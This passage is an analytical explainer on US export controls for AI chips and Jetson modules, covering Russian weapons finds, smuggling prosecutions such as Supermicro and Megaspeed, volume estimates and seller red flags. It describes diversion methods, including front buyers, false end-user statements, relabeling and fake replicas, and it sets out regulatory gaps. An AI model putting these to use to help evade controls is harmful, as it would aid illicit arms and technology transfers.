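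Suppose a Chinese carmaker builds a car in Mexico with an American processor and its own automated driving software. BIS, which also worries about the American chip reaching China, will keep the car out of the United States because of its Chinese software. The processor does not help the car satisfy the connected vehicle rule, because BIS is concerned with who controls the software.

The semiconductor duty is the main 2026 import measure in this area for servers, but it affects robots less. A complete robot normally falls under a heading outside the duty, and a separately imported computer for a factory robot qualifies for the civil industry exemption. However, in September 2025 the Commerce Department opened a national security investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery, under the same law that Trump used for the semiconductor duty. Such an investigation can lead to duties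 on the robots themselves, so an importer has to check its outcome as well as the exemption for the chip.

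## Chips inside robots, vehicles and drones

A robot or drone that steers by camera has to process the images on board, because a radio link to a data center can be slow or jammed. Many manufacturers use Nvidia's Jetson modules for this. A Jetson is a computer with its processor and memory on a board that fits in one hand.

AI servers are expensive and few companies sell them, which helps controls on them work. Jetsons are cheap, and almost anyone can order one. SparkFun's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* lists a retail price of $249. The much faster Jetson Thor kit went on sale through resellers at $3,499, according to *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders*. A missile may need only one chip, while a company that trains large AI models needs thousands.

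### Calculating TPP for small processors

Nvidia's headline figures for these products are mostly sparse rates, which a seller has to halve before calculating TPP. Nvidia lists the Jetson AGX Orin 64GB at 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second sparse and 138 trillion dense.

138 × 8 = 1,104

The lowest TPP limit for processors in 3A090 is 1,600, so this module is outside the entry whatever its die area.

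Nvidia's *Back to School* gives only a sparse rate for Jetson Thor, 2,070 trillion operations a second at 4 bits. Half of that is 1,035 trillion.

1,035 × 4 = 4,140

This TPP is high enough for 3A090, and the performance density would be too, even on the largest single die a factory could print. Thor is not covered only because 3A090 excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers. A successor 16% faster would fall under 3A090.a even if Nvidia sold it only for robots.

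| Processor | Advertised rate (trillion a second) | Dense rate | TPP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 67 at 8 bits | 33.5 | 268 | Below every limit |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 157 at 8 bits | 78.5 | 628 | Below every limit |
| DRIVE Orin-X (vehicles) | 254 at 8 bits | 127 | 1,016 | Below every limit |
| Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | 275 at 8 bits | 138 | 1,104 | Below every limit |
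| DRIVE AGX Thor (vehicles) | 1,000 at 8 bits | 500 | 4,000 | Excluded as a non-data-center chip |
| Jetson Thor | 2,070 at 4 bits | 1,035 | 4,140 | Excluded as a non-data-center chip |

Nvidia labels the AGX Orin and Jetson Thor rates as sparse, and the table assumes that the others are too. The result for the two smaller Jetsons would be the same either way, but the classification of DRIVE AGX Thor depends on this assumption. If its rate of 1,000 trillion were dense, its TPP would be 8,000 and the chip would fall under 3A090.a even in a family car. That is unlikely, because Jetson Thor belongs to the same chip family and Chinese carmakers already sell cars with the DRIVE version. A carmaker should still get the dense rate from Nvidia in writing.

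A module outside 3A090 usually falls under 4A994, an entry for ordinary computers, or 5A992.c, for mass-market encryption. BIS controls both entries only for anti-terrorism reasons, so classification alone doesn't require a license for shipments to most countries, including China. A seller may still need one because of the destination or the user.

### Russia and Belarus

Section 746.8, in eCFR's *Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*, requires a license to send Russia or Belarus any item that is subject to the EAR and has an ECCN, so a processor's speed hardly matters. The section also covers long lists of industrial goods, luxury goods and other products that have no ECCN.

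Jetsons can be subject to the EAR even if no American factory touched them. Samsung's 8-nanometer process produces the Orin chip, according to Ditty (2022), in *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip*. BIS dealt with such products in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), which created two foreign direct product rules:

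- **The Russia and Belarus rule, § 734.9(f).** It covers items that have an ECCN or appear on certain lists, if someone made them with US technology, software or equipment from almost any part of the control list. The seller must know that the item is going to Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or into certain products made in or bound for those places.
- **The military end-user and procurement rule, § 734.9(g).** It covers any type of item, including one with no ECCN. The seller must know that a company with "footnote 3" beside its name on the Entity List is involved. BIS uses this mark for Russian and Belarusian military users and for the companies that buy for them.

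BIS refuses every application involving a footnote 3 company. It normally refuses other applications too, but decides some case by case, such as those for flight safety or medical needs.

Both rules depend on what the seller knows. If a distributor in Malaysia sells an Asian-made Jetson to a student in Shenzhen, the module is probably not subject to the EAR, but if the distributor knows that the student will send it to Moscow, the module is subject to the EAR and the sale needs a license. The same is true of a DRIVE Orin-X inside a Chinese car that the manufacturer sells to a Russian dealer. A separate rule for Iran works similarly.

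#### The high-priority list

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan drew up a Common High Priority List of about 50 tariff codes for goods that Russia needs for its weapons. The top tier consists of four codes for integrated circuits. Lower tiers cover radio and navigation equipment, other electronics, mechanical parts such as bearings, and manufacturing and testing equipment.

The list shows sellers and banks which orders to examine most carefully, but does not itself require a license. It uses tariff codes because these appear in customs records, while ECCNs often don't. But the code for processors is so broad that it covers both AI chips and washing machine controllers. Customs may also classify a complete Jetson module as a computer or a computer part, so a bank that checks only the top tier could miss it.

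### Military buyers in China

For China, § 744.21 requires a license to supply many otherwise lightly controlled items, including those in 4A994 and 5A992, to a "military end user" or for a military end use. Military end users include the armed forces and can include a private company or university that develops weapons. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but a seller also needs a license if it knows that an unlisted buyer is doing military work.

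Chinese researchers used a Jetson TX2i to control the fuel supply of a scramjet, an engine for hypersonic missiles, according to TweakTown's *Scientists are now using cheap NVIDIA chips to control hypersonic weapons*. The article describes the module as free of US export restrictions on China. The performance limits don't cover the module, but a seller that knew about the missile research could have needed a license under § 744.21.

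The military end-user rule applies only to items already subject to the EAR, which is its main weakness. The US has no equivalent for China of its broad rules on Russia, and the foreign direct product rule for AI chips does not cover processors outside 3A090. An Asian-made Jetson module shipped from Taiwan to a Chinese missile laboratory may therefore be outside the EAR, even if the distributor knows what it is for. A footnote on the laboratory's Entity List entry could bring the module under the EAR. The laboratory may also find it harder to get Nvidia's software lawfully, since a download from an American server is an export.

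The rule that would extend restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones did not return in November 2026 because BIS extended its suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the suspension also covers companies owned by those on the Military End-User List. A missile maker's subsidiary is therefore not automatically restricted during the suspension, though its own military work could still trigger § 744.21.

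### What investigators found in Russian weapons

Investigators have reported Nvidia Jetson modules in at least four types of Russian weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* identifies one in the Lancet-3, where it processes images and lets the drone find and follow targets.

Ukrainian military intelligence reported the other three. It found a Jetson Orin in the V2U attack drone, inside a Chinese-made Leetop A203 minicomputer (C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine Reveals AI-Guided Russian Drone Built with Foreign Components*). Most of the other parts were also Chinese, but the drone had a Sony image sensor and an Irish relay (Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U has only one satellite navigation module, so it probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures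 of the terrain, which would make it harder to jam.

UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that in June 2025 the agency described a modified Shahed drone, marked MS001, with a Jetson in its signal processing unit. The agency's database entry, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), identifies the part as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a product for students and hobbyists.

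The most informative find came in August 2026, from the wreckage of an S-71M cruise missile. The wreckage contained a module marked TE980M-A1, which matched the Jetson Orin NX 16GB, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. Other markings indicated that the processor was packaged in October 2025.

Some accounts of the missile claim more than the evidence supports. HotHardware links the Jetson to a Chinese Honpho camera, but ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) lists that camera among the parts of a different weapon, the Geran-4 drone. The Jetson could run target-recognition software, but finding the module does not show what software the missile used.

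Ukraine has an interest in showing that sanctions need tightening, so independent confirmation is valuable. The Lancet-3 report provides some independent support for the general pattern, and Nvidia has not disputed in its published replies that the modules are its own. The Ukrainian agency also believes that Russia still cannot fully replace foreign high-tech parts, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). The finds are weaker evidence for that claim, since Russia may use a Jetson simply because it is easy to get.

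#### Nvidia's replies

In 2025 Nvidia said that Jetsons were consumer-grade products, not available in Russia and not designed for military use. It promised to "cut off" any distributor that violated US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. In a more cautious statement in 2026, Nvidia added that many resellers offered used Jetsons and that it could not track products after selling them. It promised "appropriate action" against customers who broke the rules.

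Resale is plausible in general, but the dates make it less so for the S-71M. Nvidia stopped direct sales to Russia in 2022 and released this model a year later (OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*), so the module was not left over from lawful Russian stock. If the October 2025 date is right, the processor was packaged at most ten months before the Ukrainian announcement. In that time someone had to mount it on a module, sell it, get it to Russia, build it into a missile and fire the missile. A previous owner could have used it briefly, but a new module from a distributor seems more likely.

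#### What a marking can prove

A genuine marking identifies the manufacturer and model, and a date code shows the earliest date the part could have left the factory. A serial number may also let Nvidia find the first customer. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, the NACP, keeps a database of foreign components for tracing supply chains, which it describes in *Engine, generator and several dozen foreign-made chips in the Russian UAV Granat-4*.

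The route after the first sale is much harder to establish. The Leetop computer suggests that the V2U's Jetson reached the drone inside a Chinese product, but it does not show whether Leetop, a dealer or a later owner sold the computer to Russia, or whether any of them knew where it was going. The Ukrainian database entry for the Shahed's module includes a request for information about its origin and supply chain.

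### A Chinese robot in Germany and Russia

Suppose a company in Shenzhen builds a $20,000 inspection robot with a $2,000 Jetson AGX Orin made entirely in Asia. It sells the robot to a German dealer, who later gets an order from a Russian factory. Neither the robot company nor the factory is on a US list.

| Shipment | Is the module subject to the EAR? | US license |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen to Germany, for use there | Ordinarily not | Not required |
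| Shenzhen to Germany, when the seller knows the robot will go on to Russia | Yes | Required |
| Germany to Russia | Yes | Probably not required |
| Shenzhen straight to Russia | Yes | Required, and BIS would normally refuse |

In the third row, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is relying on the German government to stop the sale. Germany is one of the partner countries that, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746*, have committed to "substantially similar" controls on Russia. Shipments from those countries do not need a license under the two Russian foreign direct product rules. The dealer still can't lawfully make the sale if EU sanctions prohibit it.

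The table uses "probably" because the exclusion for partner countries names the license requirements for the two foreign direct product rules, but not the general requirement for every item with an ECCN. On a literal reading, the module could be exempt from the foreign direct product requirements and still need a license under the general one. The exclusion would then achieve almost nothing, so BIS presumably did not intend this.

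If the module were American-made instead, it would be 10% of the robot's price, so the robot could go from Shenzhen to Russia without exceeding the 25% de minimis limit. The controlled share would be zero if the robot shipped from Germany, because BIS does not count US parts controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons when a robot leaves a partner country for Russia. But the module would need a US license if the dealer removed it and shipped it to Russia separately.

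The German dealer could also sell the robot to a company in Kazakhstan that plans to send it to Russia. Kazakhstan is not a partner country, so the Kazakh company would need a license for the final shipment if it knew the destination.

### Whether lower limits would help

BIS could lower the 3A090 limits and narrow the data center exclusion so that the controls cover small modules. This would change little for direct sales to Russia, which already need a license, but it would help in China and other countries through which modules reach Russia. Every module above the new limit would be subject to the EAR worldwide, which would also close much of the gap in the military end-user rule.

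Limits low enough to cover these chips would also cover common consumer electronics. The Orin NX in the S-71M has a TPP of 628, while Nvidia's RTX 4060, an ordinary gaming card, has about 968. Covering the Orin Nano in the Shahed would require a limit of 268 or less, below the roughly 280 of the AI processor in an iPhone 15 Pro. BIS would have to either license a large part of the world's consumer electronics or write so many exclusions that buyers could use them to get around the rule.

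Manufacturers of farm machines, hospital robots and warehouse equipment would bear much of the burden. Some would switch suppliers. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a robotics forum discussion, a developer responded to the increase by asking what others used, and listed AMD, Intel, Raspberry Pi and Chinese chips as alternatives. The developer thought Jetson had the most mature software, so switching would take work. A weapons program can probably do that work more easily than a small robot company.

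A rule based on the user would be better targeted. BIS could extend the approach of the Russian military end-user rule to China, so that an Asian-made Jetson became subject to the EAR when a seller knew it was for a missile laboratory. Students and robot companies could keep buying the modules without a license. Such a rule would still do little about a reseller who asks no questions and sees no warning signs. A weapons program that needs a few hundred modules can also buy them from many shops.

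## How servers are diverted, and how many chips get through

US prosecutors allege that one group sent $510 million worth of accelerators to China over a few weeks in 2025, although diverting a data center's worth should be much harder than buying a few hundred Jetsons from many shops.

### What a supplier can see

Nvidia sells many of its data center chips to companies that build servers. A builder may sell to a distributor, which sells to a data center, so Nvidia can be three sales away from the company that uses its chips. Nvidia knows how many chips the builder bought. The builder knows who ordered the servers and usually has a signed statement that the buyer will use them itself, but neither company can see whether the buyer later ships them elsewhere.

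The paperwork also becomes less specific once the chips are built into servers. An invoice for loose H100s names the chip, but a shipping document for the finished product may list only "computer server" and a model number. The same tariff code can cover servers with and without AI chips, so to a customs officer in Singapore the shipment looks like an ordinary server on a common route.

Until November 2026, shipping servers to an intermediate country such as Malaysia usually required no license, so BIS had no application to review. The violation came when someone sent the servers on to China, and that person might never have dealt with the manufacturer.

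Four patterns recur in charging documents, official statements and press investigations:

| Pattern | What the supplier sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Front buyer | An order from a company outside China | The company is buying for a customer in China. |
| False end-user statement | A signed promise that the buyer will keep the servers | The buyer already plans to pass them on. |
| Relabeling | Nothing unusual, because it happens after the sale | Someone hides the product's brand or identity. |
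| Resale after installation | Servers running in a real data center | The owner later removes some and sends them to China. |

Resale after installation is the hardest form of diversion to catch at the time of sale, because the buyer may have been telling the truth when it signed its statement.

### The Supermicro case

The largest US prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

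According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers and claim to be their end user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the Southeast Asian company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun preparing some of the thousands of non-working replicas the group used to deceive inspectors. The group allegedly showed replicas to Supermicro's auditors in August 2025 and later to a US Commerce Department officer.

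The company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. That was about 5% of Supermicro's revenue in the period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Prosecutors say the scheme sent "massive quantities" of servers to China, but they have given a value only for those diverted between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers, but that figure is for everything the company bought.

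Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. Chang was still a fugitive in October. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew.

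Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said after an independent review in August that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That statement does not cover Liaw, who had already left. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers passed through a company in Thailand to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. Taiwan has separately indicted nine people over smuggled B300s.

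### Smaller US cases

Alan Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors estimated that only about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hao Global had been inactive for a decade before it began buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Its paperwork described the first shipment, which went through Singapore to Hong Kong, as "Computer Servers".

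In a related investigation, prosecutors charged a New York man with hiring workers to cover Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the work in a New Jersey warehouse, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day.

A Florida case involved Janford Realtor, a company that never handled any real estate despite its name. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes charges against four people for sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. According to the indictment, the group received more than $3.89 million from China. The allegations had not been proven when the department announced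 them in November 2025.

The front companies in both states would have looked odd to a supplier that checked them, one because it had been dormant and the other because of its name. The buyer in the Supermicro case was more convincing because senior people at the manufacturer allegedly vouched for it.

### The Singapore fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to suppliers about who would use their servers. The suppliers had sold the servers to local companies, and the servers then went to Malaysia. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but deceiving a supplier is a crime under its own law.

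Two of the men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, worked for the Aperia group, a cloud computing business. The third, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors said the alleged fraud involved about $390 million, of which $250 million related to Aperia and $140 million to Li, according to CNA's *About US$390 million involved in alleged fraud*.

In July 2026 Singapore prosecutors charged four companies in the case and expanded their Aperia fraud allegations to cover purchases from Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. Police also barred the sale of a house worth about 55 million Singapore dollars. In November prosecutors charged a fifth person and two more companies over 917 servers bought from Aperia for more than $100 million. The next hearing for those defendants is on 4 January 2027, according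 to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*.

Officials have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. If the 917 servers cost only slightly more than $100 million, they averaged about $110,000 each, less than a third of the price of the eight-H100 server in the earlier examples, so many may have had fewer or slower chips, or none. Investigators have not announced where the servers went after Malaysia, so the $390 million is the size of the alleged fraud, not the value of goods smuggled to China.

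### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud computing company that began as the local unit of a Chinese video game business. It and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making it the largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg figure in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

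Megaspeed put servers in Malaysia and rented them to Alibaba, which was lawful at the time. It allegedly also sent some servers from Malaysia to Century Litong, a technology company in Shanghai, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in PTI's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). The Journal also reported that Li Ming, the defendant in the Singapore case, took part in Megaspeed's major decisions. His lawyers declined to comment, and Singapore has not charged Megaspeed.

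In December 2025 Megaspeed said there was "no evidence" that it had exported chips to China illegally, according to the Associated Press article *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*. The company says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

#### What the checks found

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list the next month. On 24 June, BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side. The two departments described these steps in a joint statement in November 2026 but did not say what the agents found. They announced no charges against Megaspeed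 or Alice Huang, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes.

In October 2025, Nvidia said its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and that it had no reason to believe anyone was diverting the chips. But it had stopped selling to the company four months earlier. A supplier can reasonably drop a customer that is under investigation without deciding that the customer is guilty, but Nvidia has not publicly reconciled its statement with its decision to stop selling.

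Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025. In February 2026, its police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases. They returned her passport, warned her for playing down her role in the company and barred her from coming back, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Singapore says it repeatedly asked the United States for help with records from Supermicro, which had supplied servers, but received little.

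Indonesian police found empty server racks in a raid on a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to a headline carried by HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. The empty racks show that equipment is missing or never arrived, but they don't show where it is.

#### Treasury against Commerce

In November 2026 the dispute turned to why Washington had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing "for months". He said the decision belonged to the Commerce Department and that reporters should ask that department about it. He also questioned whether Nvidia had known its customer and whether it had sold to "pass-through shell companies", according to Smialowski's *US Treasury chief blames Commerce Dept for failure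 in Nvidia scandal*.

Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce in a letter of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A day later, Commerce and Justice issued a joint statement listing 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump. The departments did not explain why Megaspeed was missing from the list.

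There may have been an investigative reason to wait, since a listing can warn a suspect. That reason was weaker after June 2025, because agents had by then questioned the chief executive in person. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Justice asked the Commerce agents later that year to pause their work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. A pause could be routine when criminal prosecutors take over, but neither department has given an explanation.

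Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban. The accounts of his remarks include no evidence for this, but it is plausible because a "no sell" list covers only Nvidia's own sales. Megaspeed could have tried to buy finished servers through a distributor or a subsidiary with another name.

#### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

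News reports in early November said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and that US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. In a letter to employees on 8 November he acknowledged an affair without naming the woman. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia made Colette Kress interim chief executive.

The spying allegation remains unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, Reuters could not verify the claims, and Beijing denies them. Singapore said it had not been investigating her for espionage. No public evidence shows that the relationship helped Megaspeed obtain chips or that Jensen Huang knew of any diversion.

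On 17 November Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back. A few days later it voted unanimously to bring him back, after Trump called in to its meeting, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. Nvidia said senior US officials had assured it that his return posed no risk to national security. The board also set up a committee to oversee export control compliance.

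#### The Entity List at last

On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products, a lower standard than finding that they had done so. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, which calls the listing a mistake and plans to challenge it.

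Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that chips such as the H100 are already subject to the EAR worldwide under the advanced computing rule, so the listing covers them and replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect, because BIS did not put footnote 4 beside the names and TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan. That argument holds only for slower foreign-made chips. An H20 made in Taiwan can be outside the EAR, and without footnote 4 the listing does not bring it in.

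### Estimates of the smuggled volume

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its researchers relied heavily on press reports about smuggling networks and individual deals. The range is wide mostly because they had to make assumptions about how much smuggling went unreported. The reports can also mislead, because dealers may exaggerate their stock and two journalists may describe the same shipment.

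In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. It based the figure on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. The figure is closer to a count than the CNAS estimate, but it includes only the deals its reporters found.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, later estimated a total of a few hundred thousand to more than a million "H100-equivalents" through the end of 2025. This is not directly comparable with the CNAS figure because it covers several years and counts a faster chip as more than one H100. On TPP alone, a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

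#### Checking the estimates against the court cases

The cases give a rough check that none of the researchers had in 2025. At $350,000 for a server with eight accelerators, the price in the earlier examples, the sums convert as follows:

| Amount | What it represents | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Prosecutors' estimate of what reached China in the Hsu case | 1,100 |
| $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in the Supermicro case in a few weeks | 11,700 |
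| $2.5 billion | Everything the buyer in that case ordered in two years | 57,000 |
| $4.6 billion | Everything Megaspeed and its affiliates imported | 105,000 |

The last two rows are upper limits on what those buyers could have diverted, and Megaspeed's figure may be far lower because it ran real data centers. B200 servers cost more than the server in the example, so the same money would buy fewer chips.

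If prosecutors are right about the $510 million, a single group moved more chips in a few weeks of 2025 than CNAS's lower limit of 10,000 for all of 2024. The two figures cover different years, but the lower limit now looks too low. Those weeks also overlap with the three months the Financial Times examined, and the one alleged scheme would account for about half of the newspaper's $1 billion minimum. This suggests that the real total was well above $1 billion.

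The upper part of the CNAS range has less support. At the same price, 140,000 chips would cost about $6.1 billion. The known cases for one year total far less, so the 140,000 figure could be right only if most of the trade went undetected. This is possible, especially since the Supermicro buyer passed for a normal customer until 2025, but the known cases cannot confirm it.

#### Compared with what China gets in other ways

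A count of chips is misleading because the chips China can get lawfully are mostly slower than the smuggled ones, so the table multiplies each quantity by the chip's TPP. It treats every smuggled chip as an H100, which overstates the total if many were A100s.

| Source of chips | Quantity | TPP each | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled in 2024, CNAS lower limit | 10,000 | 15,832 | 0.2 billion |
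| Smuggled in 2024, CNAS median | 140,000 | 15,832 | 2.2 billion |
| H20s sold lawfully in 2024 | About 1 million | 2,368 | 2.4 billion |
| Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, at most | 200,000 | About 12,500 | 2.5 billion |
| Licensed H200s, August to October 2026 | About 80,000 | 15,832 | 1.3 billion |

The H20 figure is an analysts' estimate. The Huawei limit comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The H200 figure is the earlier estimate based on Nvidia's revenue.

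If CNAS's median estimate is right, smuggling added nearly as much computing power in 2024 as all of Nvidia's legal H20 sales. But smuggled H100s would have mattered more for training models, while the H20s were better suited to running them.

Rented computing may now be a larger source than either. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The projection was made before the November rule had any effect. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, that would not prove smuggling, because the companies could have rented the chips abroad.

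#### Those who dispute the scale

In a May 2025 interview, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. Insider.gr's *Nvidia* reports his argument that Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons and that its customers monitor themselves carefully because they want to keep buying. The Supermicro indictment alleges that $510 million of servers were on their way to China in the weeks around the interview.

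The argument from weight is also weak because it applies to complete racks with 72 chips, while the court cases mostly involve loose accelerators or ordinary servers that fit on a pallet. Freight companies move two-ton machines every day, and a smuggler with convincing paperwork does not need to hide the shipment.

Nvidia made a stronger argument to the Financial Times, that building data centers from smuggled products is a losing proposition because it provides service and support only for authorized products. A large cluster needs spare parts and software updates, so smuggled chips are probably less productive than the same chips in a supported data center. Buyers who pay well above the US price evidently still find them worthwhile.

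Nvidia's Singapore billings are a very poor guide to where its chips are, because many multinational companies pay through an office there and take delivery elsewhere. Nvidia attributed 22% of its billings in one quarter to Singapore, which some US critics took as a sign of smuggling on a huge scale. But a Singaporean minister told parliament that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products physically delivered there, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025).

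## Finding violations and proving them

Billing records can't show where chips are, so enforcement depends on someone noticing a suspicious order, building or repair request, and BIS expects the seller to notice first.

### What a seller has to notice

BIS calls a suspicious circumstance a "red flag". Its general list, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, dates from 1996 and had 29 entries at the start of 2026. Some entries could apply to any product, such as a customer who declines routine installation or a freight company named as the final destination. One entry, on training AI models with controlled weights, lost its basis when the November 2026 rule removed the control on those weights.

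In May 2025 BIS added 11 red flags for AI chips in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). They include:

- a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, or whose orders rose sharply afterwards
- a delivery address at a home, law office or virtual office
- a customer that won't say where its ultimate parent has its headquarters
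- a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers
- a cloud company that can't confirm its users are not headquartered in China.

The first of these applies to almost every customer in the AI boom, because an honest data center company is likely to have been founded, or to have started buying far more chips, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A seller can use this kind of purchase history to decide whom to question, but it is weak evidence that a customer is smuggling.

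The site's electricity supply is a better test. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 200 such servers need about 2 megawatts before cooling. A customer whose lease provides half a megawatt can't run them all there.

BIS also advised extra scrutiny of data centers able to run at least 10 megawatts of AI servers, which is roughly 1,000 servers or 8,000 H100s. As few as 758 H100s exceed the November 2026 limit on renting to Chinese companies, and they fit in 95 servers that draw less than 1 megawatt. A seller that only scrutinizes data centers of 10 megawatts or more will miss ones a tenth of that size that could exceed the rental limit.

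Companies following the BIS guidance would have caught some of the known smugglers but missed others. BIS suggests checking whether a new customer was incorporated after October 2022, but Hao Global, the long-dormant Texas company in the Hsu case, was incorporated earlier and would have passed that check.

### Resolving a red flag

A seller that sees no red flags can generally rely on what its customer says. It has no duty to investigate further unless the EAR expressly require it, as they now do for data centers. If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about it and then reconsider everything it knows. If the answers explain the problem, it can ship. Otherwise it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a license application. A seller that ships anyway risks a finding that it had "knowledge" of the violation.

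Suppose the customer with the half-megawatt lease sends a contract for another 3 megawatts, starting before the servers arrive. If the electricity company confirms the contract, that resolves the question about power, which a promise to "arrange power later" would not. Any question about who owns the customer would remain open.

The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years. A useful file would show what raised concern about a sale, what the seller asked, which documents it checked and who approved the shipment. If the file shows that the seller noticed a red flag and shipped anyway, with no record of any checks in between, prosecutors can use it as evidence against the seller.

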